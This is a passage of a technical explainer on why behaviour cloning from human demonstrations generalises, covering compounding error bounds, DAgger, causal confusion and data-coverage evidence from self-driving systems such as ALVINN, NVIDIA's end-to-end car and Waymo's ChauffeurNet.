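# Why imitation learning from human demonstrations generalises, and what data coverage it requires

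## Learning by copying, and why it might be expected to fail

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded behaviour, usually people's. Engineers use it for tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. A car can learn to steer from hours of human driving, and a robot arm can learn to hang up a shirt from people who guide it through the motions. A language model learns to write in a similar way, by predicting human text one piece at a time.

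The recorded demonstrations never contain every situation the machine will later meet. Some of the missing situations are new surroundings, such as a room no demonstrator entered, and others result from the machine's own mistakes. Imitation often works anyway, but researchers disagree about why, and about how much the recordings must cover for it to work. This matters in practice because people have to spend time producing demonstrations.

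A demonstration is a recorded sequence of what a demonstrator, either a person or a program, observed and did. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but the method works the same way however skilled the demonstrator is. A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what the learner observes to what it does. A rollout is one run of the learned policy acting on its own. The horizon, written H (T in many papers), is the number of steps in the task. A robot that picks a new action 50 times a second has a horizon of 1,000 steps in a 20-second task.

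### Behaviour cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats copying as a prediction problem. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the recipe. The engineer cuts the demonstrations into M separate pairs, each made of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it, and ignores the order in which they occurred. A network π with adjustable parameters θ receives each situation and predicts the action. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

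L(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, π(sⱼ; θ))

The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction falls from what the demonstrator did. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the loss is usually the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions, ‖a − π(s; θ)‖². For a choice among separate options, such as the buttons of a game controller, the network outputs a probability for each option, and the loss is −ln π(a | s; θ), the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's choice. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. An optimiser adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of pairs.

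Learning by copying is ordinary supervised learning, the method behind image classifiers, with observations in place of photographs and actions in place of labels. It needs no score for good behaviour, and the learner does not have to try out actions during training.

The choice of loss affects what a policy learns when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, squared error is lowest for the average of the two, which is straight ahead. According to the slides of Stanford CS 224R's *Imitation Learning*, such differences are very common in practice, especially when several people collect the data. A network that can represent a distribution over actions, with one peak on the left and another on the right, can fit this data, but that doesn't settle how the policy will act in situations the data don't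 cover.

### The learner produces its own test

A policy's mistakes affect the inputs it receives next, unlike an image classifier's. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates this with a learner that can only steer a car left or right. Sooner or later it steers differently from the human driver, and the car leaves the centre of the lane. The next camera image looks unlike nearly everything in the training data, because the human stayed in the centre. The learner is more likely to err again on an unfamiliar image, which takes the car nearer the edge, where the images are even rarer in the training data.

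This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in much of the literature. The resulting growth of small mistakes is called compounding error. The first mistake can have many causes, and Santana's list includes a network too small to reproduce the demonstrator's decisions, a finite dataset, noisy sensors and delays in the controls.

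Sometimes the feedback comes through the learner's record of its own actions. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe a car that receives its previous action as part of its input. In human driving, the best predictor of braking now is having braked a moment ago, so the network learns to rely on it. Once the car brakes by mistake, that braking becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking.

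Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Bagnell reports an experiment with a video racing game in which a simple linear predictor learned to steer from screen images. Its error on held-out data (examples of the human's driving not used in training) was close to its error on the training data, so by the usual standard it had learned well. But when it drove on the track, it failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of additional human driving data brought that rate near zero. The held-out examples also came from the human's path, so they measured only how well the learner would do if it never strayed from that path.

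### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the total cost that a policy π can expect over H steps. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. (A held-out test set estimates exactly this number.) Writing π* for the demonstrator's policy, the result, in the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

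J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

Suppose one error did not make others more likely. A learner that makes H decisions, gets each wrong with probability ε, and loses at most 1 per error would then have an expected extra loss of at most Hε. The second factor of H arises because a mistake can lead to more errors throughout the rest of the run.

To see how, suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and let εₕ be the learner's error rate at step h. These rates average ε over the H steps, so they sum to Hε. Suppose also that the demonstrator and the learner start from the same place and meet the same chance events. They are then in identical situations until the learner first departs from the demonstrator's choice, so the probability that this first departure comes at step h is at most εₕ.

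After that departure the learner may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, and ε carries no information about its behaviour there. So assume the worst: the learner pays the full cost of 1 at step h and at every step that remains, while the demonstrator would have paid nothing. That makes H − h + 1 steps. Weighting each possible first mistake by its probability gives

extra cost ≤ Σₕ εₕ (H − h + 1) ≤ H Σₕ εₕ = H²ε

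where the second inequality simply rounds every remaining stretch up to the full length H. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle sum is εH(H + 1)/2, about half the bound. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on a lecture by Bagnell, get εH(H − 1)/2 because they start counting one step after the mistake. The square survives either way. A task that is twice as long offers twice as many occasions for a first mistake, and leaves about twice as many steps for that mistake to spoil.

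With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and a horizon of H = 100, the expected extra cost without feedback is 0.1, or one bad step in every ten runs. The bound with feedback is 10, a hundred times as much. The tighter sum gives about 5, because about 90 per cent of runs contain no mistake and the rest go wrong at a random moment, losing half their length on average. At H = 1,000 the bound reaches 1,000, the cost of failing at every step, so it gives no useful guarantee even though the learner still chooses correctly 99.9 per cent of the time in the demonstrator's situations.

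Some tasks do behave this badly. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, gives a contrived example with two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. In the first round, the right button is the one shown in a picture. In each later round, the right button is the same as in the previous round if the picture shows 0, and the other button if it shows 1. A demonstrator who never errs can treat the last button pressed as the previous right answer, and a learner that copies this rule matches every demonstration. But after one wrong press, the rule gives a wrong answer in every round until a second slip cancels the first. For a sequence problem of this sort, a formula quoted by Ross and colleagues gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps with ε = 0.001.

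This bound is a worst case, and mistakes do less damage in most tasks. Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a wide flat field with walking along a narrow ridge. Someone who missteps one time in ten would cross the field safely but die on the ridge. The theory represents this difference with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. When the demonstrator could get back on course in a few steps, u is small, and Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uHε, which grows only in proportion to the horizon.

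This second bound, however, measures ε on the situations the learner itself reaches. Being able to recover from an error helps only if the learner has learned what the demonstrator would do after one. One way to provide this information is to let the learner act and have the demonstrator label the situations it gets into, as the DAgger algorithm does. Otherwise, the demonstrations must already contain it. Spencer and colleagues also give a bound for plain behaviour cloning, which learns only from the demonstrations. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a situation and how often the demonstrator does. The extra cost is then at most the smaller of HCuε and H²ε. If the learner visits no situation more than three times as often as the demonstrator did (C = 3), and no single error adds more than five steps' worth of cost (u = 5), the bound in the earlier example falls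 from 10 to 1.5. If the learner reaches even one situation that the demonstrator never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, worst-case error depends much less on the horizon than earlier theory suggested. In continuous control, however, errors can grow exponentially, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains.

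### Why it works as often as it does

Behaviour cloning is widely used, although the quadratic bound alone would suggest that it works only for short tasks. Lecture slides from the University of Washington follow the bound with the question: "So what's with all the cool demos?" The Stanford slides list imitation-trained robot systems from Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA and Figure, and driving models from Waymo and Wayve. Behaviour cloning also doesn't always need much data. In a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that OpenVLA, a general robot policy trained in advance on other data, adapts to new tasks on a robot arm with 10 to 150 demonstrations.

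Demonstrations cannot cover every image a learner might see. A 32-by-32 image of black and white pixels can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, a number with more than 300 digits, and real cameras record far more detail. Only a tiny fraction of those images could come from a road or a kitchen, but even those are too many to collect. Bagnell makes the same point about driving, and adds that even with an exhaustive dataset, the network might be unable to do well on all of it at once.

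The puzzle may partly be an artefact of the tests. Spencer and colleagues re-examined the simulated control tasks on which researchers usually compare imitation methods, and found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. They think these tasks are easy because the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, so with enough data ε can fall close to zero, leaving few errors to compound. They doubt that this is true of real driving or robotics. But machines trained by imitation do work outside simulators, and there are three main explanations for why. A robot arm that learns to put cups on a shelf from fifty demonstrations in one kitchen can serve as an example for all three.

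Human demonstrators sometimes stray from the intended path and correct themselves. A driver drifts and steers back, or a person guiding the arm misses the handle, opens the gripper and tries again. Behaviour cloning copies these corrections, so the learner learns something about how to recover from its own mistakes, whereas the derivation assumed that it knows nothing useful once it has left the demonstrator's path. *CS285 DRL Notes* (2026), written up from a university lecture, describe the resulting paradox that data with some imperfect behaviour and recoveries can make a policy more robust than cleaner data would.

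If this is the main reason for success, imitation should fail when the demonstrator never makes mistakes. An arm trained on fifty faultless cup placements should start well, slip, and be unable to recover. Five hundred faultless placements would help little, whereas a handful of recorded recoveries should make a visible difference. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that successful episodes alone do not necessarily teach recovery. Imperfect demonstrations have a drawback, though, because a learner that copies the correction may also copy the fumble before it. Santana notes that cloned policies do inherit their demonstrators' hesitations and jerky movements.

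One explanation is that imitation generalises when the demonstrations are varied. If they cover enough kitchens, cups, starting positions and people, most of what the learner meets will be close to something in the data, and the network only has to fill the gaps between neighbouring examples. If this is right, imitation should fail outside the range of the data. An arm trained in one kitchen should do badly in a second, and fifty more demonstrations in the first kitchen should hardly help, while fifty spread over fifty kitchens should help a great deal. Varied data should also make the arm's slips matter less, since a dataset with many starting positions and routes is likely to include the positions that slips lead to.

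If this is right, more data is a poor substitute for more varied data. Gao and colleagues describe cases in which a larger dataset made a policy worse, because a few sources dominated it and the network learned shortcuts that worked only on data from those sources. But they also cite work by Belkhale and colleagues in which more diverse situations did not always help, so the explanation has to cover which differences matter.

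A network first turns the raw image into an internal encoding, called a representation, and then computes its action from that. If the network has learned to encode little more than where the handle is relative to the gripper, two kitchens that differ in almost every pixel can have similar representations. Behaviour learned in the first kitchen then carries over to the second, even if the demonstrations never covered it.

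On this account, giving the arm a network with a better encoding should let it handle more situations with the same demonstrations. Training on data with no robot actions, such as captioned photographs from the web, should also improve its behaviour. Gao and colleagues report that including web data in the training mixture for π0.5, a robot policy, helped it to handle objects it had not seen before. Imitation should fail where the encoding discards information that matters, for example where it does not distinguish a full cup from an empty one, although the two need different handling. It should also fail where a new situation calls for a movement that nobody demonstrated, since a robot can recognise an unfamiliar cup and still have no suitable way to grip it.

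The explanations can all be true at once, which makes them hard to test separately. Demonstrations from fifty kitchens will contain a wider variety of mistakes than demonstrations from one, and they may also push a network to encode handles instead of wallpaper. Researchers can separate these effects only by changing one thing at a time. They could delete the corrections but keep the same kitchens, spread a fixed number of demonstrations over more kitchens, or replace the encoder without changing the data.

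### What the data can cover

Much of the disagreement about how much data imitation needs comes from using the word "coverage" for different things. In general, it means the extent to which the demonstrations contain the situations the learner will meet. Local coverage concerns situations slightly off the demonstrated paths that the learner reaches through its own errors, such as a gripper two centimetres to the left of the handle. The quadratic bound is about local coverage. In the setting of that bound, the learner and demonstrator face the same task from the same starting points, and the only distribution shift is the one the learner causes. Spencer and colleagues' ratio C in effect measures local coverage.

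Coverage of scenes and objects concerns differences that exist before the learner acts, such as another kitchen, a taller cup or evening light. The bound guarantees nothing about performance under these differences, because even a policy with ε = 0 in one kitchen has no measured error rate in another. A dataset can have a lot of one kind of coverage and little of the other. For example, a thousand flawless placements in a thousand kitchens cover scenes very widely but teach almost nothing about missed grasps, while ten clumsy placements in one kitchen teach a policy about missed grasps but little about other scenes.

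The robot may also have to combine familiar elements in a new way. It may have put a red cup on the shelf and a blue bowl in the sink, and then be told to put the red cup in the sink. Success in such cases is called compositional generalisation. A learner that is good at it needs much less data, because with twenty objects and twenty places, twenty demonstrations can include every object and every place but leave out 380 of the 400 pairings.

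## Driving from human examples: adding recoveries to the data

Researchers first encountered the shortage of recovery examples in road driving, where they also began to create them artificially. Good drivers rarely leave the middle of their lane, so hours of their driving contain few examples of steering back to it.

### Shifted camera images

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted van. He trained the first version on simulated road images (*ALVINN*, 1988). Generating the 1,200 images he needed took about six hours of computer time. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, reports that the network still did badly on real bends that were sharper than the simulated ones. He then trained the network to imitate a human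 driver. While the person drove, the network received the camera image as its input and the person's current steering direction as the correct answer.

This data would never show the van off-centre. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, therefore used software to shift and rotate each image, making 14 more in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to six degrees. He knew the camera's position relative to the ground, so the software could use perspective geometry to produce the new views. For each one, a simple steering model calculated the direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead, which added recoveries to the data that the driver had never performed.

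The network had 960 input pixels, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Training took about 50 rounds. In each round, a fresh camera image and its variants replaced 15 of the 200 examples in memory, and Pomerleau chose which to replace so that a long straight stretch would not displace the examples of curves. After five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the van could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, on parts of the road that were not in its training data. It drove for up to half a mile at a time, although Pomerleau trained a separate network for each kind of road.

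NVIDIA returned to the idea with a much larger network and real side cameras in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The team mounted three cameras behind the windscreen, though the finished system steered using only the centre one. The other two recorded roughly what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further left or right. To simulate other shifts and all rotations, software warped the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted trees and other cars, but the team found that it did little harm to training.

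The label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds. The team drew the size of the shifts from a bell curve twice as wide as the one measured for human drivers, in effect choosing how much local coverage the data would have.

The team trained on about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, and kept only the parts where the driver stayed in a lane. On a typical local trip the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, there was about one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of a multi-lane highway without a takeover.

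Bojarski and colleagues wrote that the car would slowly drift off the road without the altered images, but they reported no test of the same network trained without them.

### ChauffeurNet and invented mistakes

Waymo, the self-driving car company, did report a comparison of this kind in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), which trained a network on nearly 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network's input was a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights, the planned route and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian. Its output was the car's path over the next two seconds, which a separate controller turned into steering and braking. Because the input was a drawing rather than a photograph, the team could change the car's position in an example without warping an image.

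A model trained on this data by plain imitation handled stop signs, red lights and lane following. But on a narrow street with a parked car, it often got stuck behind the car or hit it.

The team's first remedy was to alter the recorded paths. They took a stretch of driving, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees there, and fitted a smooth curve through the new midpoint and the original ends. The second half of the curve shows a recovery, but the network might also copy the mistake in the first half, so the team gave each altered example only a tenth of the weight of a real one.

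Their second remedy was to add losses that penalise bad outcomes directly. For collisions, the loss was

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

where W and H are here the width and height of the drawing in pixels, B is the predicted probability that the car will occupy a pixel, and Obj is 1 where another road user will be and 0 elsewhere. The loss is large when the predicted path runs through something. A similar loss penalised leaving the road. On human driving alone these losses would soon have little to correct, because a network that roughly copies careful drivers predicts few crashes on their data. Some of the altered paths did run into other cars or over kerbs, which kept the losses useful throughout training.

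Bansal and colleagues then added the ingredients one at a time and let each version drive in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Hits the parked car | Recovers from a bad starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half the time | never |
| Altered paths added | about half the time | half the time |
| Collision, road and related losses also added | about half the time | half the time |
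| Same, with half the weight on imitation | about half the time | always |
| Same, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | 10 per cent | always |

The right-hand column is good evidence that recoveries matter. With the same human data, adding synthetic recoveries took the policy from never returning to its lane to returning half the time. But recoveries alone did not help it pass the parked car, which it did reliably only after training also penalised collisions and relaxed the requirement to copy the human drivers. With 20 runs per situation, small differences in the table mean little, but these differences are large.

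The team also ran the usual open-loop test, comparing the policies' predictions with 10,000 held-out examples of human driving. The predictions never move the car in this test, whereas in closed-loop testing the policy drives and its actions affect what happens next. Plain imitation made smaller open-loop errors than the final version but drove much worse. The final version went on to drive a real car, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

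### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

An engineer who shifts images has to guess which mistakes the learner will make. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets the learner make them:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the data.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
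4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, because the first policies are poor and on their own may spend much of their time in situations that later policies will never reach. After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game from the previous section, where the track floats in space. Extra laps of human driving, nearly all alike, had not stopped the kart from falling off. A person supplied the steering labels, about 1,000 per lap. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of DAgger and never fell after 15.

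In a second test, on the platform game Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. DAgger collected those positions along with the actions the program would take to escape them, and later policies learned to get free.

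DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability, the quantity u from the previous section: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator then takes over. To see how it replaces the quadratic bound with a linear one, let Jₖ be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first k steps and the demonstrator acts for the rest. J₀ is then the demonstrator's cost and J at step H is the learner's, so the gap between them is the sum of H small changes:

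J(π) − J(π*) = Σₖ (Jₖ − Jₖ₋₁)

Each term compares two runs in which the learner acts up to step k − 1 and the demonstrator acts after step k. Only the choice at step k differs. If both would choose the same action there, the term contributes nothing, and if they would not, it contributes at most u. Let ε′ₖ be the probability that they disagree at step k, in the situations the learner itself has reached, and let ε′ be its average. Then

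J(π) − J(π*) ≤ u Σₖ ε′ₖ = uHε′

With u = 5, ε′ = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the extra cost is at most 5, whereas the quadratic bound is 1,000. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, however, u is as large as H and the bound is quadratic in H again. More labels don't help with a fall that the demonstrator could not have stopped either.

Unlike behaviour cloning, DAgger collects data in the situations where ε′ applies. Each time it retrains, it picks the policy that would have done best on all the rounds so far. Ross and colleagues use a result from online learning theory to show that, under suitable conditions on the loss, at least one policy in the sequence will then be nearly as accurate in the situations it encounters as the best single policy could be on all the collected data. For that accuracy to be high, some policy the network can represent must fit the demonstrator's answers across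 all of those situations. In theory the number of rounds needed grows at least roughly in proportion to uH, but the kart needed far fewer rounds than the 1,000 or so steps in a lap.

### Why people make awkward labellers

A program can easily label thousands of situations, but the task is harder for a person, who has to say how they would steer while the car does something else. The wheel they turn has no effect, so they can't feel whether a correction was too strong and adjust it, as they would in normal driving. It may also be impossible to put a human driver into the hazardous situations that a half-trained policy gets into, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

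Intervention-based variants, such as HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), give the person real control of the car. The policy drives while the person watches. When something looks wrong, the person takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the person's driving goes into the dataset, so the labels come from ordinary driving and are concentrated on recoveries, which normal demonstrations lack.

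The drawback of takeovers is that the supervisor decides which of the learner's situations enter the data. A supervisor who tolerates a drift records no correction until it becomes serious, and one who reacts late records only late recoveries. The linear bound depends on the learner's error rate over all the situations it meets, but takeovers sample only some of them.

### When more information makes a driver worse

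Recoveries do not solve every problem with cloned drivers. De Haan and colleagues describe two networks trained on the same drives. One receives images of the dashboard and the view through the windscreen, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the data well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule is nearly always right in the recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the rule never makes the car start braking.

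This error is called causal misidentification, or causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. Testing on held-out human driving can't reveal the error, because the light and the braking occur together there too.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested how common the problem is by adding the previous action to what the policy observed in standard control tasks and video games. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Without it, policies approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, but with it they needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted held-out actions more accurately but played worse.

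In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA-V, a policy that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not. But it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269 on the study's scale) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the numbers varied a lot between runs. The training data already included perturbations inspired by DAgger, so adding some recoveries had not removed the problem.

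Bansal and colleagues had met the same problem in ChauffeurNet. A network that can see its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down. They hid the past positions in half of the training examples, so the network had to learn to stop from other inputs. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then chose among the subsets either by scoring trial runs or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the subsets disagreed most. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, but they report that the second method needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the narrower case of a policy that repeats its previous action, using a method that needs only recorded data.

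More varied data helps with some misleading cues. Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. The van drove well in the training direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because the network had been steering by the ditch, which was now on the left. Training in both directions would presumably have weakened that cue. Varying the roads doesn't remove the brake-light cue, because the light accompanies human braking on every road. Breaking that link requires cases where the light is on but the car should release the brake at once, or where it is off but the car should start braking. DAgger supplies these cases whenever the learner brakes by mistake or fails to brake.

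Researchers still disagree about what to call these failures. Spencer and colleagues attribute them to covariate shift caused by feedback from the learner's own actions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats the whole family as causal confusion and considers it unsolved, since each instance has needed its own fix and the general remedy, asking the demonstrator during rollouts, is expensive. It also describes a case in which copying an input produces part of the correct output exactly. Because the shortcut is then the exact solution to the imitation problem, no amount of data would remove it. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) notes that in real-world robotics and driving, performance often depends heavily on which inputs a policy receives, and more data does not necessarily change that.

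### Whether more driving data is enough

Companies now have far more human driving data than NVIDIA's 72 hours, and recent studies have measured how much the extra data helps. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained camera-based policies at NVIDIA on datasets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the last. Open-loop error kept falling as the datasets grew, but more and more slowly. They extrapolated that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and 5 per cent would take 273,000. A larger network trained on about 3,000 hours matched the smaller network's best result.

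Closed-loop driving stopped improving much sooner. On two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road rose until the dataset reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, even with 32 times as much data. Neither larger planning networks nor altering the images' colours or textures raised this plateau. Naumann and colleagues attribute it partly to covariate shift and suggest adding recovery trajectories or using DAgger. Bojarski and colleagues' car had managed ten miles of real highway after training on 72 hours of data with shifted images. This contrast is consistent with covariate shift, although a simulator and a real road are too different for a fair comparison, and the simulator's unfamiliar look may have caused some of the failures.

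Working at a larger scale, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to train 84 models of up to 118 million parameters in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. The number of failed closed-loop scenarios fell towards a floor, following a power law in training compute. A scenario counted as failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

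The team increased model size along with data, though, so this result doesn't show the effect of data alone. They estimated that the best use of ten times as much computing power is to train a model about four times as large on a dataset not quite three times as large. The set-up also differed from NVIDIA's in ways that probably made errors less likely to compound. The models received tracked objects and maps instead of camera images. Each test lasted 30 seconds, and at every step the system sampled 128 possible paths and chose one close to the rest, with some preference for paths that made more progress.

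Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found a plateau in a smaller study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. Their cloned policy, trained on nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data, improved little in closed-loop tests after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of its own actions in a simulator, collided and left the road much less often. It overtook the cloned policy in progress towards the goal after 1,000 scenes and eventually covered 99 per cent of the distance.

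They also examined the networks' representations by training simple classifiers to predict from them where nearby vehicles would be a few seconds later. More data made the cloned policy better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions the information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late. When the researchers corrected these predictions inside the network, its planned path often became safer, so the policy was using them to plan. More of the same driving had not taught it to recognise the danger in time. Most recorded driving is uneventful and straight, so 50 more hours of it add few near-collisions. Removing other vehicles from a scene, which should make driving easier, made the policies drive worse, a sign that they still relied partly on misleading cues.

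Other groups have gone back to creating the missing situations. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) alters the car's recorded path, generates a corrected one and renders what all the car's cameras would have recorded, much as Pomerleau did with one small image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses DAgger with a program as the demonstrator. This program, the teacher, is first trained by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, where it receives the exact positions of nearby cars. A student that receives only simple rendered images then drives every car in the scene, and the teacher labels what each car should have done. Finally, the researchers adapt the student's image processing to real camera data.

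Rowe and colleagues compared versions of the same planner on HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. The version trained on human driving had an average driving score of 35.7. Adding SimScale's data raised this to 38.1, and the self-play student, which had no human paths to copy, reached 38.5. For a simpler version of the planner, switching from human driving to self-play raised the score from 20.7 to 33.2. In the most extreme scenarios, however, the planner trained on human driving alone did better, scoring 32.5 compared with 21.6 for the self-play student.

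## Discrete actions: when longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that cloning often doesn't need far more demonstrations as tasks get longer, although the quadratic bound suggests that it does. Their result holds when training uses the logarithmic loss and the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. It applies most directly to discrete actions, such as joystick moves or words.

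The measure here is regret, which is the demonstrator's expected total reward minus the learner's. Let R be the range of the total reward, or the most a run can earn if the least is zero. A task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure has R = 1 however long it takes, while an H-step game with up to one point per step has R = H.

### Counting whole runs instead of single steps

The older reasoning goes from the error rate ε to regret, and then from the number of demonstrations to ε. As in the quadratic bound, the learner departs from the demonstrator's choices somewhere in a run with probability at most Hε. A departure costs at most R, so regret is at most RHε. Now let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| their number, and n the number of demonstrations. Standard learning theory puts ε at around log|Π|/n, using the natural logarithm. Together these give

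regret ≲ RH log|Π| / n

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". When R = H this is H² log|Π|/n, so a task ten times as long would need a hundred times as many demonstrations.

Both steps are valid, but each is tight for a different kind of policy. In a task of 1,000 steps, a policy that is wrong at every step of one run in a thousand and perfect in all the others has ε = 0.001, and so does a policy that makes a single mistake in every run. The first has about a 37 per cent chance of agreeing with 1,000 demonstrations, because the rare kind of run may never come up, but it does little harm on average. The second could do great harm, but a single demonstration is enough to expose it. The older bound combines the harm the second policy could do with the difficulty of detecting the first.

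Foster and colleagues therefore replace the per-step error with a comparison of whole trajectories. When neither the demonstrator nor any candidate policy acts at random, a few lines are enough to show the effect. Let p be the probability that a candidate would depart from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). The chance that any of the |Π| candidates with a departure probability of p or more gets through is then at most |Π|e^(−pn). This falls to a chosen failure probability δ when p = log(|Π|/δ)/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that fits every demonstration satisfies

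regret ≤ R log(|Π|/δ) / n

and H has gone.

Networks usually output probabilities, so they can be trained with the logarithmic loss, −ln π(a | s). Summed over a demonstration, this loss equals −ln X, where X is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to each of the demonstrator's actions. X is therefore the chance that the policy would have made all of those choices, and minimising the loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. If the demonstrator is deterministic, regret is at most R times the average of 1 − X over the demonstrator's runs.

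Classical results on maximum likelihood control that average through the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over runs, P and Q:

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

with the sum taken over all possible runs τ. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result, D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The regret is again of order R log|Π|/n.

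Suppose there are 10³⁰ candidate policies, the task either succeeds or fails (R = 1), and δ is 1 per cent. Then log(|Π|/δ) is about 74. With 1,000 demonstrations, the bound for deterministic candidates is 0.074, so the learner fails at most 7.4 percentage points more often than the demonstrator, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. At 1,000 steps, the older formula gives a bound of 74, which is useless because the difference in failure rates cannot exceed 1. The older formula would need a million demonstrations to give 0.074.

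Real networks have far more than 10³⁰ possible settings. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has log|Π| of up to about 22 million, so the result guarantees nothing with a thousand demonstrations. Theorists can replace log|Π| with finer measures of complexity, but the result is more useful for predicting how the amount of data needed changes with task length than for working out how many demonstrations to collect.

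The proof also doesn't rely on the learner recovering from mistakes. It assumes that the learner loses the whole of R at the first departure, just as the quadratic argument assumed the worst after a mistake. Regret stays small because departures become rare. The learner can therefore succeed at long tasks without any recorded corrections, if there are enough demonstrations for the set of candidates.

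### One policy for every step

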